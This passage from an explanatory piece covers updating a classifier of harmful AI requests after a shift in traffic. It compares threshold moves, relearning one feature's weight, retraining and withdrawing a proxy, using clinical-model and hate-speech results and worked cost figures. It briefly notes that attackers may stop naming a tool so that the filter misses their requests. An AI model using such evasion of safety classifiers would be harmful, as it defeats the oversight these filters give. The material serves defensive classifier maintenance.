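When new labels are scarce, a small repair can work better than a full refit. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, updated a model of survival after lung transplants every quarter, using about 456 patients and 60 deaths each time. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities:

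| Update | Numbers refitted | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |

Changing the intercept adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, which for a yes-or-no decision is equivalent to moving the threshold. Refitting the whole model caught up with changing the intercept on the Brier score when it used two years of data. The comparison somewhat favours changing the intercept, because the death rate had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%, and an intercept can correct that kind of change.

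*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a series of statistical tests for choosing between these updates. Schnellinger and colleagues tried a procedure of this type, and with one quarter's data it did worse than always changing the intercept, with a Brier score of 0.116. A simple order of repairs may therefore be enough for a small team:

| What the newly labelled sample shows | Repair |
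|---|---|
| Harm is more or less common, but each feature is as common as before among harmful requests and among harmless ones | Move the threshold |
| One proxy has become more or less common among harmful or harmless requests, and the other features have not | Relearn that proxy's weight |
| Several features have changed, there is a new kind of harm or a new policy, or a new underlying model ranks requests poorly | Retrain |
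| The proxy's link to harm changes again before the team can detect and correct the last change | Withdraw the feature |

Suppose harmful requests rise from 1% to 2% of traffic and nothing else changes. A request with only the content signal now has a 20.5% chance of being harmful, up from 11.3%. The developer can keep the old scores and lower the threshold from 16.7% to 9.0%, so the classifier flags these requests.

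**Relearning one weight.** Suppose the audit finds that 50% of harmful requests name a tool. With the new weight, a request with only the content signal scores 17.5%, just enough to be flagged, and the monthly cost falls from 30,990 to 29,800. With a fine-tuned language model, the developer can instead fit a small logistic regression on the model's score and whether the request names a tool. If attackers dropped the name because the classifier used it, the refitted weight will probably be too high again, as in Frankel and Kartik's model.

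When a developer retrains the classifier, the new examples have to include requests that the old one didn't flag. Xin and colleagues retrained theirs on 800 examples, most of which were likely misses or likely false alarms. On the newer comments, recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, and the published accuracy implies no increase in false alarms. On the adversarial hate speech, recall rose from 71% to 85%, but the false positive rate implied by the accuracy also rose, from about 63% to 71%. A developer should therefore compare the old and new versions at the same false positive rate, and accept the new one only if it also beats the smaller repairs on held-out new requests.

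In the earlier example of a fall to 30%, keeping the proxy was worthwhile only if its link to harm lasted at least 1.35 months for every month that a fall went unnoticed. A team that needs two months to notice and correct a fall should therefore withdraw the proxy if the link usually lasts less than about 2.7 months. The team should then retrain the classifier without it and check the features that correlate with the proxy. Reviewers can keep recording the proxy in audited requests in case the link recovers. If users broke the link on purpose, though, they may break it again once the proxy returns to the classifier.
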